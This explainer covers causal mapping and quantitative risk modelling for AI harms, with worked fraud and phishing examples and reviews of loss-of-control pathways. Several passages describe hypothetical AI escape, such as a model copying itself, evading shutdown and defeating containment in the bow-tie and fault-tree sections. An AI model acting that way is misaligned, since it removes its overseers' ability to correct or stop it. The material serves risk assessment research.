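# Causal mapping of pathways from AI capabilities to harms in risk assessment

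## What is causal mapping, and why was it recommended to AI companies?

Causal mapping is a risk analysis technique in which a group writes down events, draws arrows to show which events they believe influence others, and then studies the finished diagram. Political scientists and management researchers have drawn such maps since the 1970s. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommended the technique to companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that equal or surpass people across a wide range of mental work.

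Causal mapping addresses a gap in how developers test their models. A test can show that a model has a capability, such as finding weaknesses in software, but whether anyone is harmed also depends on who gets hold of the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Similarly, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than outputs, because they measure neither the likelihood of harm nor its size.

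The code of practice under the EU AI Act has the same gap. It names four systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, but does not explicitly link them to particular capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can support compliance with the code, relied on a team of experts to draw the links in a structured discussion. The team linked loss of control, for example, to a model's ability to copy or improve itself and its ability to contribute to AI research.

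International standards divide risk assessment into three steps. Risk identification finds risks and their sources, risk analysis examines their causes, consequences and likelihood, and risk evaluation determines whether a risk is acceptable or needs action. Causal mapping is part of risk analysis. A mapping session begins with brainstorming a list of events, which may reveal new risks, but its purpose is to work out how those events affect one another.

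### From political beliefs to project risks

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published *Structure of Decision*, a book about the "cognitive maps" of political elites, in 1976. The maps showed what leaders believed caused what, so that readers could follow how they reached their decisions. An arrow on such a map is therefore evidence of what someone believes, but it doesn't establish that the belief is true, even when the map is about an AI system.

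Management researchers, including Colin Eden, Fran Ackermann and John Bryson, later turned mapping into a group exercise. Participants build a shared map themselves, on a whiteboard or with special software, whereas Axelrod reconstructed leaders' beliefs from outside. Ackermann and colleagues applied this method to project risk in a 2014 study, including a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Participants named events such as missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants declining to join the scheme, and arrows on the map led from several of these to higher project costs.

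In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, listed causal mapping among the techniques for analysing dependencies and interactions in *Risk management — Risk assessment techniques* (IEC 31010:2019). The IEC says the standard's techniques work best on moderately complex problems where some information exists. On very novel problems with little experience to draw on, conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful", and analysts may need several of them to reach even a partial understanding. Catastrophic risk from AI is a problem of this kind. Koessler and Schuett follow the advice to combine techniques and concede that established ones will not suffice, but they do not repeat the warning that these techniques might not be useful.

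### The 2023 review

Koessler and Schuett considered only catastrophic risks, by which they loosely mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. They started with the IEC standard and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100 techniques in total.

Four criteria then narrowed the list:

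- A technique had to apply to harm to society, and not only to a company's own business.
- It had to take account of unlikely but extreme events. Value at risk, which measures financial losses under normal market conditions, failed on both counts.
- Techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks dropped out, because the two researchers saw no routine task at an AGI company that could lead to catastrophe if someone performed it badly.
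- Many techniques that engineers had devised for hardware dropped out too, as poorly suited to such complex systems.

They added that companies should reconsider excluding routine tasks if employees come to oversee dangerous AI systems. That condition now looks closer to being met. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) use public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading developer operates. In their account, staff ordinarily review code written by AI agents before it enters the company's systems.

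From the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett favoured those that can handle complex interactions, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and help people think about future developments. They preferred qualitative methods because the likelihood of unprecedented events is especially hard to estimate, but they kept some quantitative ones. Where several techniques served much the same purpose, they chose one. Causal mapping fits these preferences about as well as any technique on the list.

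Ten techniques survived, in three grades. The "strongly recommended" ones are:

- risk typologies and taxonomies, which sort risks into categories;
- the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise over several rounds;
- risk matrices, which rank risks by likelihood and consequence.

Causal mapping is one grade lower, at "recommended", along with scenario analysis, the fishbone method and bow tie analysis. The lowest grade, "encouraged", covers checklists, cross-impact analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a system's controls can fail even when no part breaks.

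Koessler and Schuett give no rule for assigning the grades. Effort may explain some of them, since cross-impact analysis and STPA are the most complicated of the ten techniques, but not all, because a Delphi exercise can take months and still gets the top grade. A more likely reason is that a company has to decide which risks to treat first. A risk matrix normally requires likelihood estimates, which the Delphi technique provides and an ordinary causal map does not.

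### What the technique would do for an AI company

Koessler and Schuett's first proposed use is to map dangerous capabilities and propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves). Companies may already have lists of these, but a list doesn't show how one item might enable or hinder another. For example, a model's awareness of its own situation might affect whether it seeks power. A company could use a map of such influences to decide which capabilities to test for first and where to direct safety research. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone had already used a causal map in 2021 to look for early warning signs of transformative AI.

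They expect the technique to be particularly helpful for analyzing competition between companies, where each firm's move changes the position of the others. Their example is a system of external audits. A company could map what would happen if it announced an audit beforehand or only afterwards, or if the auditors published their findings. It could also see how much the outcome depends on standards or regulation. They also cite a 2023 map by Losi of feedback loops in AI regulation, in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones.

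The main benefit they claim is that a deliberate search for interactions will find some that people would otherwise miss. The exercise is also fairly simple and quick. Software makes the map easier to update and lets people take part remotely and anonymously, which might allow experts from rival companies to work on one map with less worry about business secrets. However, a group session can be hard to lead, and most of the software costs money, typically a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. A more serious limit is that a causal map does not include likelihoods. Some variants have numerical weights, but people do not typically use them.

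These arguments all rest on the design of the method. Koessler and Schuett cite research on the accuracy of the Delphi technique and report finding none for cross-impact analysis, but they do not address the accuracy of causal mapping. Their recommendation is accordingly modest. They say companies probably do something similar on whiteboards already and should try the full procedure with software.

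They want companies to assess risks continuously, both in general and ahead of particular decisions, but they don't tie any technique to a specific trigger. Their chart of an AI system's life cycle places causal mapping both before training and before deployment. In an earlier survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

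### Why fault trees are not among the ten

Fault trees and event trees are standard tools of safety engineering, but neither is on the list. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. An event tree starts from one event and works forward to the possible outcomes, branching where a safeguard succeeds or fails. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the starting event is a developer releasing a model that can devise highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

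Both diagrams can include probabilities. If two causes are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, an AND gate gives *p* × *q* and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With a probability of 0.1 for each cause, the results are 0.01 and 0.19. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

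Koessler and Schuett think that such trees may be too simplistic on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic risks from AI. An analyst drawing one has to reduce the sources of risk to events that either happen or do not, and arrange them in linear chains. They argue that catastrophic risks from AI involve technical, economic, political and social factors that interact.

They still kept much of fault tree and event tree analysis within other techniques. Scenario analysis can use event trees. The fishbone method, which they regard as a special type of fault tree, places an undesired event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram. Analysts then ask repeatedly why it might occur, within categories such as people, equipment and management. Bow tie analysis puts a fault tree to the left of a central event and an event tree to its right, then adds controls, which are measures that make the event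 less likely or less damaging. For a model that copies itself during training, a cause on the left might be access to additional hardware, and a preventive control might be isolation from outside networks. A consequence on the right might be copies that evade the off switch, and a reactive control might be automatic detection of copies.

Koessler and Schuett give the fishbone method and bow tie analysis the same grade as causal mapping, though they admit that both also ignore feedback loops and call both unsuitable for competitive dynamics. These judgements are consistent only if the methods are meant for different tasks, with simple diagrams for causes and controls and a causal map for interactions.

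Of the ten techniques, cross-impact analysis is the most similar to causal mapping. Experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if each of the other events occurred. Software turns their answers into a set of scenarios and a matrix, which records correlations between events rather than the influences shown in a causal map.

| Technique | Direction of reasoning | Feedback loops | Controls | Probabilities |
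|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal map | Any direction | Yes | Only if the group adds them as events | No, except in special variants |
| Fault tree | Backward from an unwanted event | No | As failures among the causes | Optional |
| Event tree | Forward from a starting event | No | As branches that succeed or fail | Optional |
| Bow tie analysis | Backward and forward from a central event | No | Yes, its main purpose | Not in the basic form |
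| Cross-impact analysis | Between every pair of events | Partly, as mutual effects within pairs | Only if experts include them as events | Yes, or ratings on a scale |

### The case for trees

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had earlier recommended different techniques. Their 2017 paper, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, proposed fault trees and event trees for the risk from superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people. In their simple fault tree, catastrophe occurs only if superintelligence is physically possible, someone builds it, it gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it acts unsafely. Experts would supply the probabilities because no data exist for much of the tree. Koessler and Schuett object that this work gives no criteria for choosing its techniques and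 considers only one scenario, in which a single AI escapes control.

Unlike the arrows in an ordinary causal map, the gates in a tree show whether either of two events is enough to cause a third or whether both must happen. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a companion model without numbers that places six conditions under an AND gate, including that containment fails and that nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely. Under this gate, blocking any one of the six prevents the catastrophe.

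The complaint about binary events is also weaker than it looks, because an event tree can have more than two branches. Barrett and Baum's tree for the date of a research breakthrough has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100. A fault tree can also join separate chains with AND gates. But an ordinary tree cannot contain a loop. Suppose one company's release pushes a rival to hurry, and the rival's haste puts pressure back on the first company. An analyst who draws this as a tree has to cut the loop somewhere. Barrett and Baum name an arms race in development as a potentially important factor, but their simple tree has no place for it.

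Later researchers have not settled whether fault trees and event trees suit AI. Touzet and colleagues adapt both as part of a wider set of tools. Carlucci and colleagues cite the 2023 review when they set aside fault trees, event trees and bow ties for studying loss of control, because control may slip away gradually, without a clear triggering event. They choose STPA and two other systems safety methods rather than causal mapping. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which diagram suits which class of AI risk.

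## How is a map from an AI capability to a harm drawn and read?

A project to bring more renewable energy to Scotland's Shetland Islands shows how a group draws a causal map in four steps.

### The four steps in a real project

*Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2012) describes three risk workshops that the authors ran for an electricity project in Shetland. The power station that provided most of the islands' energy needed replacing. To inform the design of a new one, the electricity company tested smart grid technology that might let the islands use more renewable power. The project appears to be the same one as in their 2014 article, *Systemic risk elicitation*.

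Each workshop had 8 to 16 participants and lasted four to five hours. University researchers and the company's project managers attended the first. Islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, attended the second, and the company's technical staff attended the third. The organisers could not include the regulator or a key supplier.

1. Participants listed risks. They worked in pairs at laptops, and each risk they typed also appeared on a shared screen, so that others could build on it.
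2. The facilitator clustered the risks into themes while participants typed. This kept the growing list manageable and made gaps easier to see.
3. Participants drew arrows. An arrow from one risk to another meant that the first "may lead to" the second. Explaining the arrows prompted people to think of further risks.
4. The facilitator picked out risks with substantial influences in both directions. Participants rated these from 0 to 100 for their impact on the project and judged which were most likely to occur within six months or by 2013. The researchers later searched each map for its most influential risks and for feedback loops.

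The first workshop produced 145 statements and 150 arrows, the second 207 and 290, and the third 156 and 197. The first map has the fewest arrows per statement because the organisers spent more of that session on themes. The number of arrows, and any conclusion based on it, therefore depends partly on how the organisers divided the session time.

On the 2014 map, cost overruns stood out as a major concern. The 2012 paper does not report whether the researchers found any loops. It reports that participants liked the exercise. One said it covered many risks "that we hadn't thought about before", and another was interested in how other people's risks affected their own area. However, this feedback comes from interviews by the researchers who designed the process. People who had not attended found the maps overwhelming and preferred lists, so the researchers used both when they reported the results.

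### Reading a map: an invented example

The following map, including its numbers, is an invented example about fraudsters who use AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives. The capability is voice-cloning quality (A), and the harm is victims' losses (H).

| Arrow | Weight | Assumed reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning quality (A) → successful fraud calls (B) | 0.6 | Better clones fool more people |
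| Successful fraud calls (B) → criminal income (C) | 0.8 | Victims send money |
| Criminal income (C) → number of fraud groups (D) | 0.5 | Profits attract newcomers |
| Number of fraud groups (D) → successful fraud calls (B) | 0.4 | More groups make more calls |
| Successful fraud calls (B) → victims' losses (H) | 0.9 | Victims lose what they send |
| Victims' losses (H) → bank checks (E) | 0.7 | Banks respond to losses |
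| Bank checks (E) → successful fraud calls (B) | −0.5 | Checks stop some payments |

A central event has many arrows going in or out. In this map, the central event is successful fraud calls, with three arrows in and two out. Successful calls are also a bottleneck, because every route from the capability to the harm passes through them. If the map is right, a measure that prevents successful calls protects victims no matter how good the cloning becomes.

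A reader finds loops by following the arrows from an event and looking for routes back to it. This map has two loops. In one, successful calls raise criminal income, which attracts more fraud groups, which make more successful calls. In the other, successful calls raise losses, which lead banks to add checks, which reduce successful calls.

A positive arrow means that two factors move in the same direction, and a negative arrow means that they move in opposite directions. To classify a loop, multiply the signs of its arrows. A positive result means the loop is reinforcing and a negative result means it is balancing, because each negative arrow reverses a change and two reversals cancel out. The income loop is reinforcing because all its arrows are positive, while the bank loop has one negative arrow and is therefore balancing. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a paper on AI governance, gives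 periodic audits of AI systems as another example of a balancing loop, since they can detect and correct a bias before it grows.

### Calculating with a fuzzy cognitive map

Signs do not show which loop is stronger. For that, the analyst needs the weights, which turn the diagram into a fuzzy cognitive map. Bart Kosko, an engineer at the University of Southern California, introduced this kind of map. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, set out the standard calculation. Each factor has a level between 0 and 1. To find a factor's next level, the analyst multiplies the current level of each of its causes by the weight of the connecting arrow, adds the results, and applies a function *f* that keeps the total within range:

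*next level of j = f(sum over all causes i of: level of i × weight from i to j)*

The simplest version leaves out *f*, which makes the update linear. With voice-cloning quality held at 1, the fraud map then settles where these equations all hold:

- B = 0.6 + 0.4D − 0.5E
- C = 0.8B and D = 0.5C, so D = 0.4B
- H = 0.9B and E = 0.7H, so E = 0.63B

Substituting for D and E gives B = 0.6 + 0.16B − 0.315B, so B is 0.6 ÷ 1.155, or about 0.52, and H is about 0.47. The numbers 0.16 and −0.315 are the products of the weights around the two loops. The balancing loop is therefore about twice as strong as the reinforcing one. If every factor except A starts at zero, B rises to 0.60, drops to 0.51 when the banks respond, and then settles. Removing arrows shows what each loop contributes:

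| Version of the map | Successful calls (B) | Victims' losses (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| No bank checks | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| No effect of new fraud groups | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Neither loop | 0.60 | 0.54 |

These figures are relative strengths, not probabilities. They support the comparison that, on this map, losses are lower with bank checks than without them. A level of 0.47 does not mean that a victim has a 47% chance of losing money, or that losses reach 47% of some sum. The weights are not probabilities either, since one of them is −0.5 and a probability cannot be negative.

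Even that comparison depends on the choice of *f*. *FCMpy* (Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2021) presents free software that offers several options. One is the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. If it is applied to every factor in the fraud map except A, victims' losses end at 0.64 with bank checks and 0.65 without. Another option sets a factor to 1 if its total is positive and to 0 otherwise, in which case losses end at 1 with or without the checks. The same arrows and weights can thus give bank checks a large effect, a tiny one or none, so a published result means little unless the analyst also states the function.

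Bounded functions are still useful because they prevent unlimited growth, which can occur in a linear map when the weights in a reinforcing loop multiply to 1 or more and nothing offsets the loop. Even with a bounded function, the map may never settle. In Adigun and colleagues' example, a 13-factor map of stroke risk, blood pressure and diabetes can alternate indefinitely.

Experts usually supply the weights and may find it easier to choose words than numbers. In the method that Mkhitaryan and colleagues describe, each word covers a range of the scale. "High", for example, runs from 0.5 to 1 and peaks at 0.75. If half the experts choose "high", a third "very high" and the rest "medium", the software counts each range according to its share of the answers, merges the ranges and takes the centre of the combined shape as the weight. It can also measure how much the experts disagree about each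 arrow, which the final weight doesn't show.

A group can also merge complete maps by averaging their weights. If an expert left a factor out, all arrows to and from it count as zero in that expert's map. For example, if one expert gives an arrow a weight of 0.6 and a second never thought of the factor, the merged weight is 0.3 when both count equally, as if the second expert had considered the influence and rejected it. Adigun and colleagues propose adjusting each expert's share of the average for the question at hand, so that experts whose predictions differ most from the combined prediction count for more. They regard such experts as the most informative, but the rule would give just as large a share to an expert who differs because they are wrong. Their demonstration cannot show whether such experts are more informative or just wrong, because its seven "experts" are random alterations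 of the stroke map.

### Maps of AI capabilities and harms

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a procedure, much like the one in Shetland, for finding early warning signs of transformative AI. Researchers ask experts what current methods cannot do and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help to achieve. A warning sign, or "canary", is a milestone that enables many others or forms a bottleneck.

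For the milestones, they used interviews that Cremer had conducted with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. The interviews asked what prevents machine learning from matching an average adult at the mental skills that economically relevant tasks require. However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. They call the map an illustration and "far from definitive". It suggests three warning signs:

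- representations that separate the different features of an input and let a system treat them as variables, which might support grammar and mathematical reasoning;
- flexible memory, which might let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations in the light of new information;
- the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The interviews support the milestones but not the arrows, and the choice of warning signs depends on the arrows. The map also ends at a capability, without linking it to any harm.

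Their other example, voter manipulation, does start from a harm. Cremer and Whittlestone describe how a study might proceed but don't carry it out. Researchers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what limits their influence. One likely answer in 2021 was that targets stopped chatting once they realised they were talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology, language development and evolutionary biology would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and would vote on arrows where they disagreed. A central milestone on that map, such as the ability to detect sentiment in text, would be the warning sign. Chatbots now hold long, fluent conversations, so a group repeating this exercise would have to look for other bottlenecks. Interviewing campaigners first is still useful because it ties the list of capabilities to an actual obstacle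 to harm.

A map can also start from the source of a risk and work forward to the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws flowcharts for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart has a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the biological flowchart, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design. A malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and people die. Controls can limit what the tool can do early in the pathway, or make a pandemic less likely or less severe later on.

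The flowcharts are most useful for showing where controls could go. In the one for gradual loss of control, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. Chin argues that limiting the capability is difficult because most people want capable AI, so most controls have to come later in the pathway. A hazard can also be something other than a model's capability. The environmental flowchart, for example, starts from data centres that use a lot of energy.

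Chin gives one scenario per risk, assigns no probabilities and does not claim to cover the other ways each harm could occur. The scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin classes gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as non-linear risks, in which feedback loops and cascading failures are particularly likely. For such risks, Chin recommends techniques like STPA over traditional ones.

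Losi's 2023 map focuses on feedback, showing that ineffective AI regulation reduces support for new rules. If lower support then leads to weaker rules, the loop is reinforcing, and one bad law makes it less likely that the next will be good. A flowchart that ends at the harm would omit this loop, which concerns how society responds afterwards.

A larger map from June 2026 connects such responses back to AI capabilities. In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues started with plain-language stories about how one development leads to another, checked them against existing research, and turned them into diagrams and then a simulation. To limit the map's size, they included a factor only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of the stories.

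In the main reinforcing loop, each advance in capabilities makes the next one easier. In the main balancing loop, more capable AI causes more harm, harm increases public anger, anger leads to regulation, and regulation slows capabilities. Each step from harm to regulation takes time and weakens the effect somewhat. The group therefore values measures that shorten the path, such as transparency laws that help governments respond faster to incidents. In a smaller model, the group finds that regulation stops runaway growth only if it catches up faster than growth accelerates.

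The numbers in the simulation are largely the group's own judgements on a scale from 0 to 1. When a result seemed implausible, the group took it as a sign of an error in the model. They have not yet tested how much the results would change with other reasonable numbers. They consider the diagram, more than the simulation, to be the main product.

### Extracting maps from text with language models

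Drawing a map by hand takes time, and several researchers now use language models to extract one from existing text. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes a three-step procedure in which the model lists the nouns in a text, selects those that work as causal factors, and then goes through pairs of factors to assign weights. The model can quote the passage behind each decision so that a person can check it. The test texts included a newspaper article about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and others. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) tests the reverse direction as well, by having a language model describe a map in words and then rebuild the map from that description.

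In March 2025, *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* called for a standard test of how accurately language models turn text into causal diagrams. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) reports results on 53 such tests. To pass, a model had to produce exactly the expected factors, arrows and signs. Eight models that run on their developers' servers passed 75% to 89% of the tests at their best settings, and the best model running on a local computer passed 77%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

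The models did best at turning a written description into a diagram. The top scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed all 24 of these tests. No model passed more than two of the three tests on indirect or ambiguous causes, though three tests are too few to rank the models. When a test limited the number of arrows, the server-based models added extra arrows 33% of the time. One extra arrow can create a loop that isn't in the text, and one wrong sign changes how a loop behaves. If a model dropped the minus sign from bank checks in the fraud map, the linear calculation would put victims' losses at 1.03, above the top of the scale, instead of 0.47.

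Leitch's tests measure whether a diagram matches a text, not whether the text is right. In *LLM for the development of FCM*, Kafantaris (2026) compares a map with an outside result. A language model builds a fuzzy cognitive map of guest satisfaction from hotel reviews, and Kafantaris compares the satisfaction the map predicts with the reviewers' star ratings. A map of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked this way, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

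## How are risk pathways turned into estimates, and who uses them?

The levels in a fuzzy cognitive map show which influences are stronger, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model also needs to know how likely and how severe a harm would be. Touzet and colleagues divide this assessment into two stages. The first, scenario building, sets out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm. The second, risk estimation, gives the scenario a likelihood and a severity, either as numbers or as ranks such as "high" and "low". They find that AI researchers tend to treat the two stages separately, so what gets quantified often depends on what is easy to measure.

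Numerical estimates make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply losses by ten. If losses then stay flat, the modellers have good reason to review their estimates, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to refute. Regulators can also use numbers to set limits. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

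### Expected yearly harm

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

For deliberate misuse, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI may attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster. They split the second term into steps and estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of completing the whole sequence.

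An invented example returns to voice-cloning fraud. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year. The chance that a victim believes the voice is 0.1, the chance that a convinced victim then agrees to pay is 0.5, and the chance that the payment goes through is 0.2. Each success costs the victim $50,000. Now suppose that AI doubles the number of attempts, the first chance, or both:

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Expected yearly loss |
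|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 10 | $500,000 |
| AI doubles attempts only | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| AI doubles the first chance only | 1,000 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 20 | $1,000,000 |
| AI doubles both | 2,000 | 0.02 | 40 | $2,000,000 |

The risk that AI adds, often called "uplift", is the increase in loss from the first row. If AI doubles both, the uplift is $1.5 million. Doubling either one alone adds only $500,000, so an analyst who studied them separately and added the results would miss a third of the uplift. A safeguard, such as a bank check, that halved the last chance would halve the loss in every row. Unlike the fraud map, this calculation doesn't include a feedback loop in which banks respond to rising losses.

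### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues obtain the numbers for such a calculation in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity their categories give 560 combinations, so they keep a small set, guided by past attacks, plausibility and the ways in which AI could help.
2. Break each scenario into parameters, which are the quantities and chances in the formula.
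3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change as models solved harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the answers into an overall estimate.

Narrow parameters in the second step are easier to match to a benchmark and show more precisely where a defence would help. But a detailed list of attack steps leaves out some routes that an expert judging the whole stage at once might have considered. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. The team therefore stops splitting a step when doing so would add more error than it removes.

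For the baseline, the team relies on historical frequencies, incident reports and review by a specialist. They tested one reviewer by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities sent to him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests he was reading critically, though the test covered only one person and errors the team had planted.

Capabilities enter the calculation in the fifth step. The team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and selects about five. For each task, they ask experts what a parameter would be if that task were the hardest an AI model could solve more than nine times out of ten. In the fraud example, experts might put the first chance at 0.14 for a model that can solve the third task and 0.2 for one that can solve the fourth. For a model halfway between them, the analyst would use 0.17, the midpoint. The team can apply the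 same relationship to new models without consulting the experts again.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi technique in which they discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. For each parameter, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

The team then fits a probability distribution to each answer. For probabilities, they use the Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For quantities such as damage, they use the related PERT distribution. A PERT distribution with minimum *a*, most likely value *m* and maximum *b* has a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6. For example, values of $10,000, $40,000 and $130,000 give the mean of $50,000 used in the fraud calculation.

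Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run selects one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the harm. If the first chance in the fraud example could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, expected losses without AI would range from $250,000 to $1 million, and the simulation would show how likely the values in between are.

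This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the parameters but leaves out random variation from year to year. It can therefore support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but not the claim that damage in a particular year has a 90% chance of exceeding that amount. The example in the paper's abstract is closer to the second statement.

### Results for cyberattacks

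*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine attack scenarios, including ransomware and infrastructure disruption. It takes the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and measures AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates at scale, which one human specialist checked for implausible values.

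In seven of the nine scenarios, the leading AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly again for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Given how much models have improved since 2025, the second set of estimates may now be more relevant.

The study found that AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by scenario, and no one term in the formula accounted for most of it. A developer who tested only whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss part of the risk. AI helped most with three of the catalogue's 14 tactics: gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the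 final damage.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and publish them mainly so that others can point to the specific numbers they disagree with.

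Cybersecurity is a relatively easy place to start because there are many past incidents and analysts can express the harm in money. Estimates for other risks are more hypothetical. Murray and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luca Righetti, who asked how much the probability of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make a dangerous pathogen. Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but make no such claim for gradual harms such as job losses. Analysts would also need to rethink the baseline for loss of control, because that risk does not exist without AI.

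### A network for risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to judge whether AI has pushed a risk past a level that society should not tolerate. A Bayesian network is a diagram without loops in which each factor has several possible states. For each factor, a table gives the probability of each state under every combination of its causes' states.

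Suppose that 60% of fraudulent emails are convincing, and that employees open 30% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. The chance that an employee opens a fraudulent email is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. If new evidence shows that AI has raised the convincing share to 90%, the result becomes 0.28. The network also works backward. With the original numbers, the probability that an opened email was convincing is 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or about 82%.

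In a full network, the last factor would be the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Analysts could vary one factor at a time to find which capability, if it improved unexpectedly, would do most to push the risk over the threshold. They could also compare defences. Evidence on phishing, the network's test case, shows why attacks and defences belong in the same diagram. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones, but an AI model detected over 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

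The threshold network from Jackson and colleagues differs from the six-step method more in purpose than in mathematics, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their steps. Murray and colleagues follow particular attacks and estimate losses in dollars, while Jackson and colleagues represent the wider balance between attackers and defenders and estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. The threshold network is also at an earlier stage. Its phishing diagram is an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities the network needs. Even a complete network could not determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

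### Estimates in bands

For unprecedented events, even a range around a best guess may look more precise than the evidence allows. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses broad bands, on the scale of orders of magnitude. Assessors assign each scenario one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band of odds for its likelihood.

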